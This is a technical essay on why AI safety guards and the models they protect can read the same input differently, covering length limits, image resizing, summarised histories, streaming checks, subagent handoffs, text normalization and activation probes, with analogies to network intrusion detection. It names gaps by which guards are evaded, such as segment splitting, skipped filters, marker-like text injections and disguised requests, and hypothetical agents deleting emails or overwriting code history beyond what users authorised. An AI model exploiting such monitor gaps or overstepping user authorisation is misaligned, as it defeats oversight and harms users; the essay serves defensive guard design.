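Guards differ widely in how much text they can read at once. Prompt Guard reads up to 512 tokens. Model Armor's limit for prompt injection and most other risks was 10,000 tokens until August 2026, when Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* announced an increase to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters.

Splitting a long text into segments, as Meta advises, ensures that the guard reads all of it, but not as a whole. Two sentences that are harmful only in combination may fall into different segments. The number of words in a segment depends on the language and the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues found that Farsi takes an average of 7.72 tokens per word with the ByT5 tokenizer and 1.36 with XGLM's. A 512-token window would therefore hold about 66 Farsi words with ByT5 and 376 with XGLM.

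When a text exceeds the length limit of one of Model Armor's filters and the filter finds nothing, it returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found", according to Google Cloud. The operator can therefore tell that the filter did not check everything, but a program that blocks only when a filter reports a match will still let the message through. The limit does not apply when Model Armor checks text in real-time streaming mode.

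The guard and the model it guards can also receive the same image at different resolutions. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* documents a guard from Meta that reads images as well as text. Models that read images usually have a maximum resolution, so software shrinks large pictures first. Suppose the employee attaches a scanned invoice 3,000 pixels wide, with small print 30 pixels high. If the invoice is shrunk to 1,500 pixels wide, the letters are 15 pixels high and still legible, but at 500 pixels wide they are 5 pixels high and probably a blur. If the guarded model receives the larger version and the guard receives the smaller one, only the guarded model can read the small print.

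Files and tool results can also reach the guard and the guarded model in different forms. Café Lumen's refund terms might be on a web page, and the search tool has to convert the page's code into something a model can read. One converter may keep a table's columns while another runs them together, separating "30 days" from the product it applies to. Model Armor checks the text it extracts from supported files, and skips files and images over 4 megabytes. A guarded model that receives each page as an image would also read charts, stamps and handwriting that the extracted text may leave out.

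### Conversations that outgrow the guard's record

In a conversation with many turns, the guard may not receive the same history as the model. *Llama Guard*, a page in the documentation of the software company Mozilla.ai, describes an interface to Meta's guard that accepts one user prompt and, optionally, one reply. If a user writes "now do the same for the second one", the guarded model can use the earlier turns to interpret the request, but a guard with this interface can't.

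Giving the guard the whole conversation solves this only while the conversation fits in the guarded model's context window. After that, the software around an agent may replace older messages with a summary. Suppose the employee said at the start that nobody should contact Café Lumen before Friday, and the summary leaves this out. The agent may then try to email the supplier on Wednesday. A guard that still has the original messages can stop it, but a guard that reads the summary can't see the instruction either. This is a new form of state desynchronization, which summarizing to save space can cause without any attacker.

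Streaming adds a difference in timing, because chatbots usually display a reply while they are still writing it. A guard that waits for the full reply may reach its verdict after the user has read the harmful part. Most open guards worked this way when *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) appeared. A guard that checks the reply as it grows can step in sooner, but it has to judge an unfinished text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on an open streaming guard, gives the example of a reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. The guard can therefore also err by stopping a reply that would have stayed harmless or by stopping a harmful one too late.

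The same uncertainty affects the guard's training, because someone has to decide at which token a reply becomes unsafe. The Qwen team had several models continue each reply from every point and checked the results with another guard. A point counted as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge also found the text up to that point unsafe on its own. The judge was necessary because models sometimes write harmful material after an innocent opening.

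A streaming guard can also learn to ignore the reply, even though it receives every token of it. In the first training set that Lenin and colleagues used, 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so a guard could do well by judging the prompt alone. When they tested their first version on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on 106,043 replies chosen to correct its errors, in which about half of the unsafe replies turned harmful partway through. The released guard, an average of the two versions, produced 38% fewer false positives on six English benchmarks.

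Some designs let the guard read a little more before it decides. In *SentGuard* (2026), the guard checks one complete sentence while the guarded model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. This adds a short delay, and harm that becomes clear only over several sentences may still reach the user before the guard can recognise it.

Streaming guards also need a record of what they have already read. Qwen's carries state from each token to the next, much as a network intrusion detector keeps a record of each connection. If the software lost that state mid-reply, the guard would have to judge the rest without the earlier text, unless the operator had saved that text and could replay it.

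### Work handed from one agent to another

A coding agent such as Claude Code can delegate part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent, and use the result. The guard that checks Claude Code's actions reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and uses the user's messages to decide what the user has authorised. Anthropic explains that inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any delegated task looks fully authorised, even if the user never authorised it.

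Suppose the employee asked only for the refund terms, and the main agent decided on its own to have a subagent delete old emails from the supplier. A guard that watched only the subagent would see what looked like a user's request to delete emails, followed by an agent deleting them. It would have read the subagent's instructions correctly, but nothing in its input would show that no user had written them. A network detector similarly lacks earlier context after a cold start.

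Anthropic therefore runs its guard at both ends of the handoff. The first check comes when the main agent delegates the task, while the guard can still compare the task with what the user asked for and block the handoff.

The second check comes when the subagent returns its results. By then, a harmless task may have gone wrong, for example because the subagent read a web page containing a prompt injection. The guard reviews everything the subagent did, and if it finds a problem, the software puts a security warning before the results instead of discarding them. This is too late to prevent the subagent's actions, although the ordinary guard has already checked each one. The second check mainly protects the main agent, and only if that agent heeds the warning. Anthropic's published error rates cover the guard as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much either handoff check contributes.

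### Identical tokens, different meanings

Most of these mismatches closely resemble those in network monitoring. A guard sold for use with any vendor's model is like a network detector that protects many machines, since it cannot match every model's tokenizer, template and length limit at once. Engineers can also investigate the differences by running a file of test texts through two tokenizers and comparing the results, much as Aubard and colleagues did with overlapping packets.

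The comparison with network intrusion detection stops holding once the tokens reach the models. When a network detector has reconstructed exactly the bytes its target received, the target's code determines what happens next, and engineers can read that code or at least the protocol specification. A language model interprets text using billions of learned parameters, with no written specification, and no set of test cases can cover every sentence. So even when the guard and the guarded model receive the same input, vG(x) = vM(x), they may understand x differently.

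The main agent and the guard in Claude Code often differ in this way. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the guard missed 17%. Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the guard had correctly identified the dangerous operation but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The guard reads both the request and the command correctly, but wrongly concludes that the request authorises the command. Anthropic tried rewording the guard's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The sample is small, though the type of error is more informative here than the exact rate.

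Instructions can change a guard model's verdict even when nearly all the text stays the same. The two stages of Anthropic's guard receive identical input except for the final instruction. The first stage must answer immediately and lean towards blocking, and it flags 8.5% of harmless actions. After the second stage, which reasons before answering, only 0.4% of harmless actions remain blocked.

Policies also differ on what counts as unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a guard with a middle label, "controversial", for content that reasonable policies might treat as safe or unsafe, and the operator can choose which way to count it. The Qwen team measured both settings with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful.

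| How the largest Qwen3Guard model treats controversial prompts | F1 on the Aegis benchmark | F1 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| As unsafe | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| As safe | 76.0 | 81.3 |

The model and its labels are the same in both rows, but it looks much better or worse depending on whether the setting matches the judgement of the people who labelled the benchmark. An operator can deal with this kind of disagreement by writing down a policy and choosing a guard that follows it, though someone still has to decide what the policy should be.

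A guard may also be less capable than the model it guards in some languages. On one multilingual benchmark of replies, Llama Guard 4 scored 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic, while the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in its stricter setting, scored 79.3 and 78.6. If an operator put Llama Guard 4 in front of a model fluent in Arabic, the guard would receive the right text but often misclassify it. Better training can evidently close much of this gap between languages.

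Mismatches in encoding, normalization, tokenization, templates, image sizes and file conversion arise before the input reaches the model. Most are engineering faults or result from a guard's developer not knowing which model the guard will protect. Length limits exist partly to save money, since processing more text takes more computing. When a delegated task doesn't show who requested it, an operator can fix this by passing on the original request. But no software can remove the uncertainty of judging a half-written reply, because the guarded model has not generated the remaining words yet.

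Differences in how the two models interpret the same text have no comparable fix. Developers can make them rarer with clearer policies and better training, but they can't check that two models understand every input the same way, as they can check that two tokenizers produce the same output. Using a copy of the guarded model as its own guard would remove the tokenization differences and reduce the differences in interpretation, but the two models would fail on more of the same inputs.

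## Removing ambiguity before or during inspection

The normalizer that Handley and colleagues proposed sits on the link between a site and the internet and rewrites ambiguous incoming packets. When two packets carry different data for the same part of a stream, it replaces the later data with the earlier data. In the four-letter example, the target might have read "nice" or "root". With the normalizer, the detector and the target both receive the meaningless string "noct", so the detector no longer has to infer which version the target read.

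Handley and colleagues looked for ambiguities by going through each protocol's packet header field by field. For each field, they asked what values it could take, how an attacker might exploit them, what a normalizer could do about it, and how that would affect legitimate traffic. They identified 73 normalizations, 62 of them for IP and TCP, and wrote a program called norm that carried out 54 of the 73.

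Many of these changes address attacks that seemed very unlikely. One sets the padding bytes at the end of a header to zero, although receivers ignore those bytes and Handley and colleagues knew of no attack that used them. They reasoned that designers will probably overlook some attacks but may still block them by removing the freedom those attacks depend on.

### What rewriting costs a network

Some normalizations cost nothing, because the packets they change or drop were invalid anyway. Others change packets that are perfectly legal.

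| Change to the traffic | What the detector no longer has to guess | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reassemble fragments before forwarding them | Which data the target keeps when fragments overlap | The normalizer needs memory for incomplete packets |
| Raise low hop counters | Whether the packet reaches the target | Breaks the traceroute tool, and packets caught in a loop may circulate forever |
| Clear the flag that forbids splitting a packet | Whether a later link drops the packet for being too large | Breaks the method by which senders find the largest packet a route can carry |
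| Stop machines from agreeing on a scaling number for their data limits | How much data the target accepts, if the detector missed the handshake | Slows fast connections over long distances |

Traceroute finds the route to a machine by sending packets with deliberately low hop counters and noting which router discards each one. If a normalizer raises the counters, the routers behind it no longer discard the packets, so traceroute can't identify those routers. Handley and colleagues left each site to decide whether to make such changes, but thought people often underrate the long-term value of keeping protocols working as designed.

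Speed was less of a problem. Handley and colleagues tested norm on 100,000 packets captured at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, using a PC that cost less than $1,000. With every check switched on, norm made 112,308 changes, an average of more than one per packet, though most were as simple as raising a hop counter. It processed about 101,000 packets a second, compared with 727,000 when it only copied them. These speeds exclude the time taken to receive and send the packets. Even so, they concluded that a version running inside the operating system's kernel could keep up with a link carrying 100 megabits a second in each direction.

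Attackers may also target the normalizer itself. They could fill its memory with fragments of packets that never become complete, or with connections that don't exist. They could also slow it down with traffic that takes a lot of computation to check, or force a restart, which would erase its records of open connections. To protect its memory, the normalizer norm limits how much fragments can use, and when memory is short it records a new connection only after a machine inside the site has replied. A guarded language-model system that adds a normalizer would likewise have one more component to defend.

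### One text for the guard and the model

The counterpart for language models is a program that converts each input x into one canonical text c(x) and sends c(x), instead of x, to both the guard and the guarded model.

Converting only the guard's copy would create a mismatch between the guard's text and the model's. NFKC turns 10³ into 103, so the guard may approve a request about 103 litres while the model works with 1,000.

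The conversion also has to be stable, meaning that a second pass changes nothing:

c(c(x)) = c(x)

Normalizing a text a second time should leave it unchanged. Otherwise, a component that repeats the step will end up with a different text. Handley and colleagues tested norm for this by feeding its output back in and checking that it came out unchanged. Joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one, so the program should join the user's message to any files and tool results before normalizing the input.

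Outgoing traffic needs the same care. Norm processes incoming packets before the detector captures them, so a machine inside the site could still use ambiguous packets to attack someone outside. Handley and colleagues suggested that sites worried about this put a normalizer on each side of the detector. The equivalent in a guarded agent is to ensure that the text the guard approves is what takes effect. If software tidies up a command before the guard reads it, the operating system should run the tidied version.

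In the notation of the previous section, the model's view is L(T(W(N(D(x))))). A canonical text removes mismatches in D (decoding bytes) and N (standardising characters), but not in T, because two tokenizers can still split the same text in different places. For the length limit L, the operator could cut the text to the shorter of the two limits before sending it to either model, much as norm trims data that exceeds the target's limit. But if the guard reads only 512 tokens, the guarded model would lose most of a long document it could have used.

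The chat format, W, can also be ambiguous. The markers that separate speakers have written forms, and a message can contain the same characters, so software has to decide whether they are text or markers. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, examined 256 tokenizers for chat models and found that every one could turn such text in a message into a real marker. The usual remedy left 56.6% of them with the same problem.

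An obvious normalization is to delete or alter anything in a message that looks like a marker. To measure how this affects legitimate requests, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions about text that contained markers, such as asking a model to copy the text or count the markers in it. A programmer debugging a chat application might make similar requests. They averaged the results over five models.

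| Treatment of marker-like text in a message | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| Delete it | 2.2% |
| Replace it with a placeholder | 23.0% |
| Replace its characters with similar ones | 24.1% |
| Keep it, but never convert it into markers | 59.9% |

The last row is Yang and colleagues' proposed method. Tokenizers normally look up markers in a separate table before they split the rest of the text. The new method empties this table for message content, while the software that builds the chat format inserts the markers' numbers directly. A message therefore can't produce a marker, but all its characters still reach the model. On ordinary tasks, accuracy was 88.9% with the method and 89.1% without it. The results show that an ambiguity can sometimes be removed without deleting anything, but the 200 questions were synthetic, so we can't use them to estimate how often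 real users send such text.

### Distinctions that users may need

Normalizing text takes little compute. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes cleaning the scanned text of 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library, in about 250 languages. The Unicode step took about 0.17 seconds per volume on a single processor core, but deciding which differences to remove was harder.

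Lowry-Duda and colleagues used two kinds of normalization, one conservative and one lossy. The conservative kind applies NFC, which changes how software stores an accented letter but not how it looks, and keeps curly quotation marks, dashes and joined letters. The lossy kind applies NFKC, turns every kind of quotation mark into a plain one, and flattens the text into a single line. They used the lossy version only internally, for tasks such as checking whether two passages were the same, and never stored it or showed it to readers.

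Even the conservative version involved a judgement about whether to keep the zero-width space, an invisible Unicode character that marks where a word or line may break in languages written without visible spaces, such as Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese. Lowry-Duda and colleagues removed it because text-recognition software inserts it inconsistently into scanned books. This makes sense for scans, but someone typing in Thai may have used it deliberately to separate words, and removing it would run those words together.

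Of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, eleven keep zero-width characters as tokens, one keeps their raw bytes, and two remove or replace them. An operator's choice of canonical form for Thai therefore also determines which models receive something close to what the user typed.

NFKC has a similar drawback. It made the XGLM tokenizer much less sensitive to decorative characters, but Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a model with this tokenizer can't faithfully represent or write those characters.

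An operator can avoid some of these losses by using the lossy text only for comparison, as Lowry-Duda and colleagues did. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the canonical text and logging whatever normalization drops. It also recommends treating decoded text as untrusted until a safety check has classified it again, since a verdict on the encoded version is weak evidence about the decoded content. The log would help engineers investigate an incident, but, like odd packets, it would make a poor alarm on its own because it would also flag harmless input, including ordinary text in the many languages that normalization changes.

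### Learning how each target behaves

Active Mapping, a technique from 2003, changes the detector's assumptions and leaves the traffic alone. A mapping program learns in advance how the network connects its machines and how each machine handles packets, and stores the results as a profile of each machine. The detector then uses the profile of a packet's destination to interpret the packet as that machine would.

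Ptacek and Newsham's nine ambiguities all depended on the network's layout or the target's configuration or operating system, which a profile can record. Profiling leaves packets unchanged, so traceroute and similar tools keep working. Handley and colleagues had doubted that anyone could build a database of profiles for a large site. Active Mapping built a prototype, adapted a detector to use its profiles and tested about 6,700 real machines. Operating systems handled packets so differently that a detector applying the same rule to every machine would often have been wrong. Using the profiles added very little work while the detector was running.

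The main weakness of a profile is that it can become out of date. Handley and colleagues considered measuring the number of hops to each machine, so that the detector could ignore packets that wouldn't arrive. They pointed out that routes inside a site can change, possibly because of an attacker, and that the detector would then be wrong until it measured again. Snort's and Suricata's models of their targets became out of date because operating systems change too. A profile also can't record temporary conditions, such as a shortage of memory.

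### A guard that uses the model's own software

A guard model's profile of its target would consist of the target's tokenizer, chat template and length limit. This is much less to learn than the behaviour of 6,700 machines, and an operator who runs an open-weight model already has the files. There are two ways to use them.

One way to remove the ambiguity is to build the guard on the same tokenizer and template as the guarded model, as Qwen did with its streaming guard. The two models then receive the same tokens, and mismatches in T and W disappear. However, each family of models needs its own guard, trained and tested separately, and the operator has to replace the guard when switching families.

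Another way to remove ambiguity is to keep a general-purpose guard but show it the text the guarded model will read. Software runs the input through the model's tokenizer, cuts it off at the model's input limit, converts the remaining tokens back into text and gives that text to the guard. For example, if the tokenizer collapses the indentation in a Python program, the guard also sees the program with its indentation collapsed, and if the model receives only the first half of a contract, the guard judges only that half. This works only if the guard can read as much text as the model can.

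The guard's own tokenizer could still lose something in this second design. The two views don't have to be identical, but the guard's view has to contain enough information to work out the model's. In other words, there has to be some function f for which

vM(x) = f(vG(x))

holds for every input. Then two inputs that look the same to the guard also look the same to the model, and the guard never has to give a single verdict on two different things.

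A guard that reads raw bytes would meet this condition for tokenization, because it discards nothing, but it would be slow. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the ByT5 tokenizer, which works on bytes, needs 4.40 tokens for an average English word, compared with 1.23 for XGLM's. Even though it receives every byte, the guard may also treat texts with and without zero-width spaces alike if its training data contained few of them.

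Customers who rent a model over the internet may not know its exact template or be told when it changes. They would have to infer its behaviour from outside, as the mapping program did, or rely on the provider's own guard.

### Parity tests

Whichever method the operator uses to make the guard and the model process input the same way, any update can make them differ again. Schwarz therefore recommends parity tests, which run the same texts through the safety-check tokenizer and the production tokenizer and compare the results. If the two are meant to be identical, the token IDs should match exactly. If they are different by design, engineers can convert each set of tokens back into text and check whether anything was lost. The same approach works for file converters, image resizing and the rules for shortening long conversations.

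Handley and colleagues set a precedent in how they tested norm. They built an editor for recorded traffic so that they could create kinds of packets that rarely occur. They kept each test packet with its correct output, and could rerun the whole collection after any change to the program to check that one normalization hadn't broken another.

Tests on ordinary messages have limited power. If mismatches affect a fraction p of messages, the chance of finding none in n random messages is

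(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, this is about 5%. So an operator who finds no mismatches in 3,000 random messages can be fairly confident that fewer than one in a thousand messages has one. A service that handles a million messages a day could still have up to a thousand mismatches daily. Attackers also don't choose messages at random, so the collection should deliberately include rare cases, such as accented letters stored in both forms, scripts without spaces, and texts just above and below each length limit.

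Where the design can guarantee a result, that guarantee is better than a test. Yang and colleagues ran a parity test on ordinary prompts, and their method always produced the same tokens as the standard software. They also tried 16,415 variations on the written forms of markers, and none produced a marker. The design guarantees this second result because it leaves no path from message text to a marker. Few other parts of the process allow such a proof, so most will need tests after every update.

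### Following every reading

A detector that can neither change the traffic nor find out how the target will interpret it can still use bifurcating analysis. When it meets an ambiguity, it splits its record of the connection in two and follows both interpretations. It can raise an alarm if either contains an attack.

In the four-letter example, the detector would have to keep every string that the letters captured so far could form.

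| Letters captured | Possible strings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n, r | 2 |
| 2 | ni, no, ri, ro | 4 |
| 3 | nic, nio, noc, noo, ric, rio, roc, roo | 8 |
| 4 | nice, nict, nioe, niot, noce, noct, nooe, noot, rice, rict, rioe, riot, roce, roct, rooe, root | 16 |

After n such letters there are 2ⁿ possible strings, because each string so far can continue in two ways. Twenty letters give 1,048,576 strings, and thirty give more than a billion. Each uncertain letter takes the sender only two packets but doubles the detector's work. Handley and colleagues note that a burst of faulty but innocent traffic could overwhelm a detector in the same way.

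The detector's workload depends on how many independent facts it lacks, rather than on how many places in the traffic look ambiguous. There are sixteen possible strings here because each packet may or may not arrive, which makes each of the four letters a separate unknown. If every packet reached the target, and the target always kept either the first version or the last, there would be only two possible strings, "noct" and "rioe", because a single fact about the target would settle all four letters.

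Handley and colleagues give a real case in which the method works well. On Telnet, an old system for logging in to remote machines, some targets erase the last character when the user presses Backspace and others when the user presses Delete. Each target follows a single rule throughout the login, so the detector can keep two versions of what the user typed, and one of them will be right however many characters the user erases.

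Bifurcation can also handle a case that a normalizer cannot. TCP lets a sender mark one byte as urgent, and a setting in the receiving program determines whether that byte stays in the main stream of data. If a sender transmits "robot" and marks the b, the program receives either "robot" or "root". Both readings are valid, so a normalizer has no correct version to choose. Bifurcation needs to follow only two versions, because in every protocol Handley and colleagues knew of, the setting stays the same for the whole connection.

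### Several readings of one text

A guard can follow several readings by checking several versions of each input and blocking it if any version looks harmful. With k versions and a guard that returns a score, the combined score is the highest one:

s(x) = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ)

This makes sense when a few shared facts account for the uncertainty. Altıntaş and colleagues' fourteen tokenizers follow only four policies on Unicode normalization, including no normalization. A guard for all fourteen could check four versions of a message, and one of them would have the right characters, however many accented letters the message contained.

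The number of versions grows quickly when the uncertainties are independent. Suppose a guard has no record of which of the last ten messages are still in the guarded model's context. If any of them could be missing, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. If the software always drops the oldest message first, there are only eleven, and if it reports what it dropped, there is one. Finding out how the software behaves usually takes much less work than checking every possibility.

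Each additional version also requires another run of the guard, or at least more text for it to read, and creates another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless items in each version. With sixteen versions, the overall false-positive rate could range from 1%, if the guard flags the same items every time, to 16%, if it never flags the same item twice. Similar versions will probably produce similar errors, so the actual rate should usually be well below 16%.

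Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, describe a filter that works this way. It checks 93 text patterns against four versions of the input, including the original and a normalized one. Because the number of versions is fixed, an attacker can't multiply the versions to check by adding more ambiguous characters. The filter's false-positive rate was 6.05% on a collection of 5,000 texts.

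That figure covers the whole filter, so it doesn't show how many false alarms came from the additional versions. The collection was also unusual because about two thirds of its texts came inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone revealed whether a text counted as harmful. With fixed versions, the guard also finds the right reading only if the designers included it.

### Why matching tokens does not match meaning

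Used carefully, these methods can remove most of the mismatches that arise before the text reaches the guard and the model. Converting the text to a canonical form gives both the same characters, and building the guard on the model's software gives both the same tokens and the same length of text. If the operator can't find out how the model will process the text, the guard can check several versions. But the guard and the model can still interpret identical tokens differently, and each method fails to prevent this for a different reason.

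Normalization needs an agreed standard form. The Unicode Consortium publishes one for characters, so two programs can convert an accented letter and get the same result, but nobody publishes one for requests. An operator could have another language model restate every message in plain terms and pass the restatement to both the guard and the guarded model. But restating a message requires interpreting it, and any misinterpretation would reach both models. The user would also lose control of the wording, which matters when the request involves a poem or a contract.

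Simple normalization does little against disguised requests either. In tests described in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), two text scanners that normalized Unicode first each let through 15 of 24 attack inputs. The set is small and the scanners were basic, searching for sensitive terms, so a guard model might do better, but the improvement would come from understanding the text rather than from the normalization.

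Profiling works when the target behaves in a limited number of ways. A mapping program can send a machine two overlapping fragments and record which one it keeps, and the machine will handle the next pair the same way. A language model's response to one ambiguous sentence is a much less reliable guide to its response to the next. Parity tests have the same limit, because they can confirm that the guard and the model both received "clean up the PR" as the same tokens, but not that both will draw the same conclusion about whether the agent may overwrite the project's history.

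Following every reading requires a list of the readings. For four uncertain letters, the list has sixteen entries, which a computer can write out. An ordinary request has no complete list, and a long one wouldn't help much, because almost any instruction is harmful under some reading. A guard that blocked on the worst interpretation would block much normal work. The guard has to decide which reading the user intended and which one the model will act on.

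Handley and colleagues set a similar limit for network traffic. They restricted norm to the protocols that carry data between machines, because a detector can't know the state of every application that will use the data. The "robot" example is just outside that limit, since the receiving program decides what the text is. A language model is an application in this sense, and nearly all the processing that matters for a request happens inside it.

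Experiments by Yang and colleagues give a rough measure of this. Their method stops messages from producing real markers, but a message can still contain text that looks like one, and prompt injections that used such text succeeded about 93% of the time even with the new method. Plain-language injections without imitation markers succeeded 62.5% of the time with the standard software and 62.4% with the new method. The models received the injected sentences correctly, as ordinary message text, and usually followed them anyway. The experiments had no guard, so the figures measure only the models' own resistance.

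## Judging the whole exchange and the model's own activations

Network detectors search the reassembled stream instead of single packets, but they may not reassemble it as the target does. A host-based detector, which runs on the target itself, avoids this problem because it can read the data after the target's own software has reassembled it. Handley and colleagues agreed that this removes the ambiguity but set the idea aside.

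Handley and colleagues objected that host-based detection would be very hard to deploy and manage. It needs a program installed and maintained on every machine, whereas a site can monitor all its traffic with a few detectors on its main links. They also thought that relying on host-based detection amounted to giving up on network detection.

Both ideas have counterparts for language models. A guard can judge a prompt and its reply together, and it can read the guarded model's activations, which are the numbers that model computes as it processes the text. Anthropic combined the two methods in Constitutional Classifiers++, which it published in January 2026.

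### From two classifiers to one

The system's predecessor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the guarded model may help with. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

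Further testing showed that judging the prompt and the reply separately can miss harmful exchanges in which each looks harmless alone.

Disguising an exchange in this way gives the attacker less accurate answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two such attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two results worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

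Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. Once the guarded model starts to reply, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt and can stop the reply partway through. The software stores the classifier's earlier computations to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every batch.

Anthropic's existing input classifier, built from its small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well when it received both the input and the reply, so Anthropic didn't need a new training method. It replaced an even smaller model that had checked replies, so the new system cost about 50% more to run.

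### A cheap check before a costly one

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A cheap classifier checks every exchange, and a costlier, more accurate one checks only the exchanges that the cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the costly one c₂, and the cheap one flags a fraction e of the traffic, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

In their cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and flagged about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, C is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. A newer base model and faster software would have cut compute threefold without any cascade.

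A cascade blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. The first classifier, which uses less compute, therefore can't catch attacks that the second would miss, and it may let through attacks that the second would catch. To keep these misses rare, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collections. This produces many false alarms, but they affect users little because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal.

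OpenAI has used a similar arrangement in which the first check, which uses little compute, only decides whether a conversation is about biology. Identifying a topic is simpler than detecting a jailbreak, but the filter also escalates harmless biology conversations, such as students asking for help with homework.

### Reading the model's activations

The lightweight classifier still had to process every exchange from scratch, even though the guarded model had already processed it. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The software normally discards them afterwards. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input.

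Anthropic's probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1, then z_t would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p_t about 0.82. The real probe uses activations from every layer, and it performed worse with fewer.

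These sums take very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe that gives a score at every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, and a single one is enough to cut off a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on an average of the last M scores:

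z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

They found that M = 16 worked best. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −4, then without smoothing, p_t would be above 0.999 and the probe would raise the alarm. With smoothing, the average score is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 give a probability of 88%, so sustained moderate scores count for more than one spike. In use, the software replaces this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight, so it stores only one number between tokens.

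The training data posed another problem. Each example had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict long before the exchange is complete. If two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph. Qwen dealt with this by working out the token at which each reply became unsafe. Cunningham and colleagues changed how much each token counts in training instead, giving it the weight

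w_t = e^(z̄_t) / (sum of e^(z̄) over all tokens in the exchange)

If three tokens have smoothed scores of −3, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95. In a harmful exchange, the probe so learns mainly from the passage that looks most harmful, and it can give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts nearly all the weight on the probe's most confident false alarm.

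Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the cascade's low-compute classifier and almost as few as the high-compute one. The published limits are that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, and that these comparisons used a fixed collection of past attacks.

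### What a probe gains

A probe has no text input of its own, so it can't have a different view from the guarded model. It reads only what the model computes from vM(x), the model's view of the input after the software has cut, converted or summarised any of it.

A probe that reads the guarded model's activations has at least some access to how the model has understood a request, which no normalizer or parity test can offer. Anthropic argues that this makes probes harder to fool, since an attacker can trick a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. That seems plausible, because a model can hardly give a useful answer to a disguised request without working out what the request is.

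The costs that deterred Handley and colleagues are much smaller here, because a company that serves one model to millions of users runs many identical copies of it, and the same probe works on all of them. The company must still train a new probe for each new model, since a probe's weights fit only one model's activations. Customers who rent the model usually can't read its activations, so usually only the provider can run this kind of guard.

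In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the cascade's cheap classifier. When it escalates an exchange, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe's score therefore still counts after it escalates an exchange. If the probe gives a score of 3 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is 0.75, which still leans towards harmful. The classifier's score would have to be below about −3.7 for the combined score to lean towards harmless.

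Anthropic ran this system on real traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which verdicts are recorded but don't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, C falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report relative to the cascade. The system used about one-fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run a model the size of Claude Opus 4.

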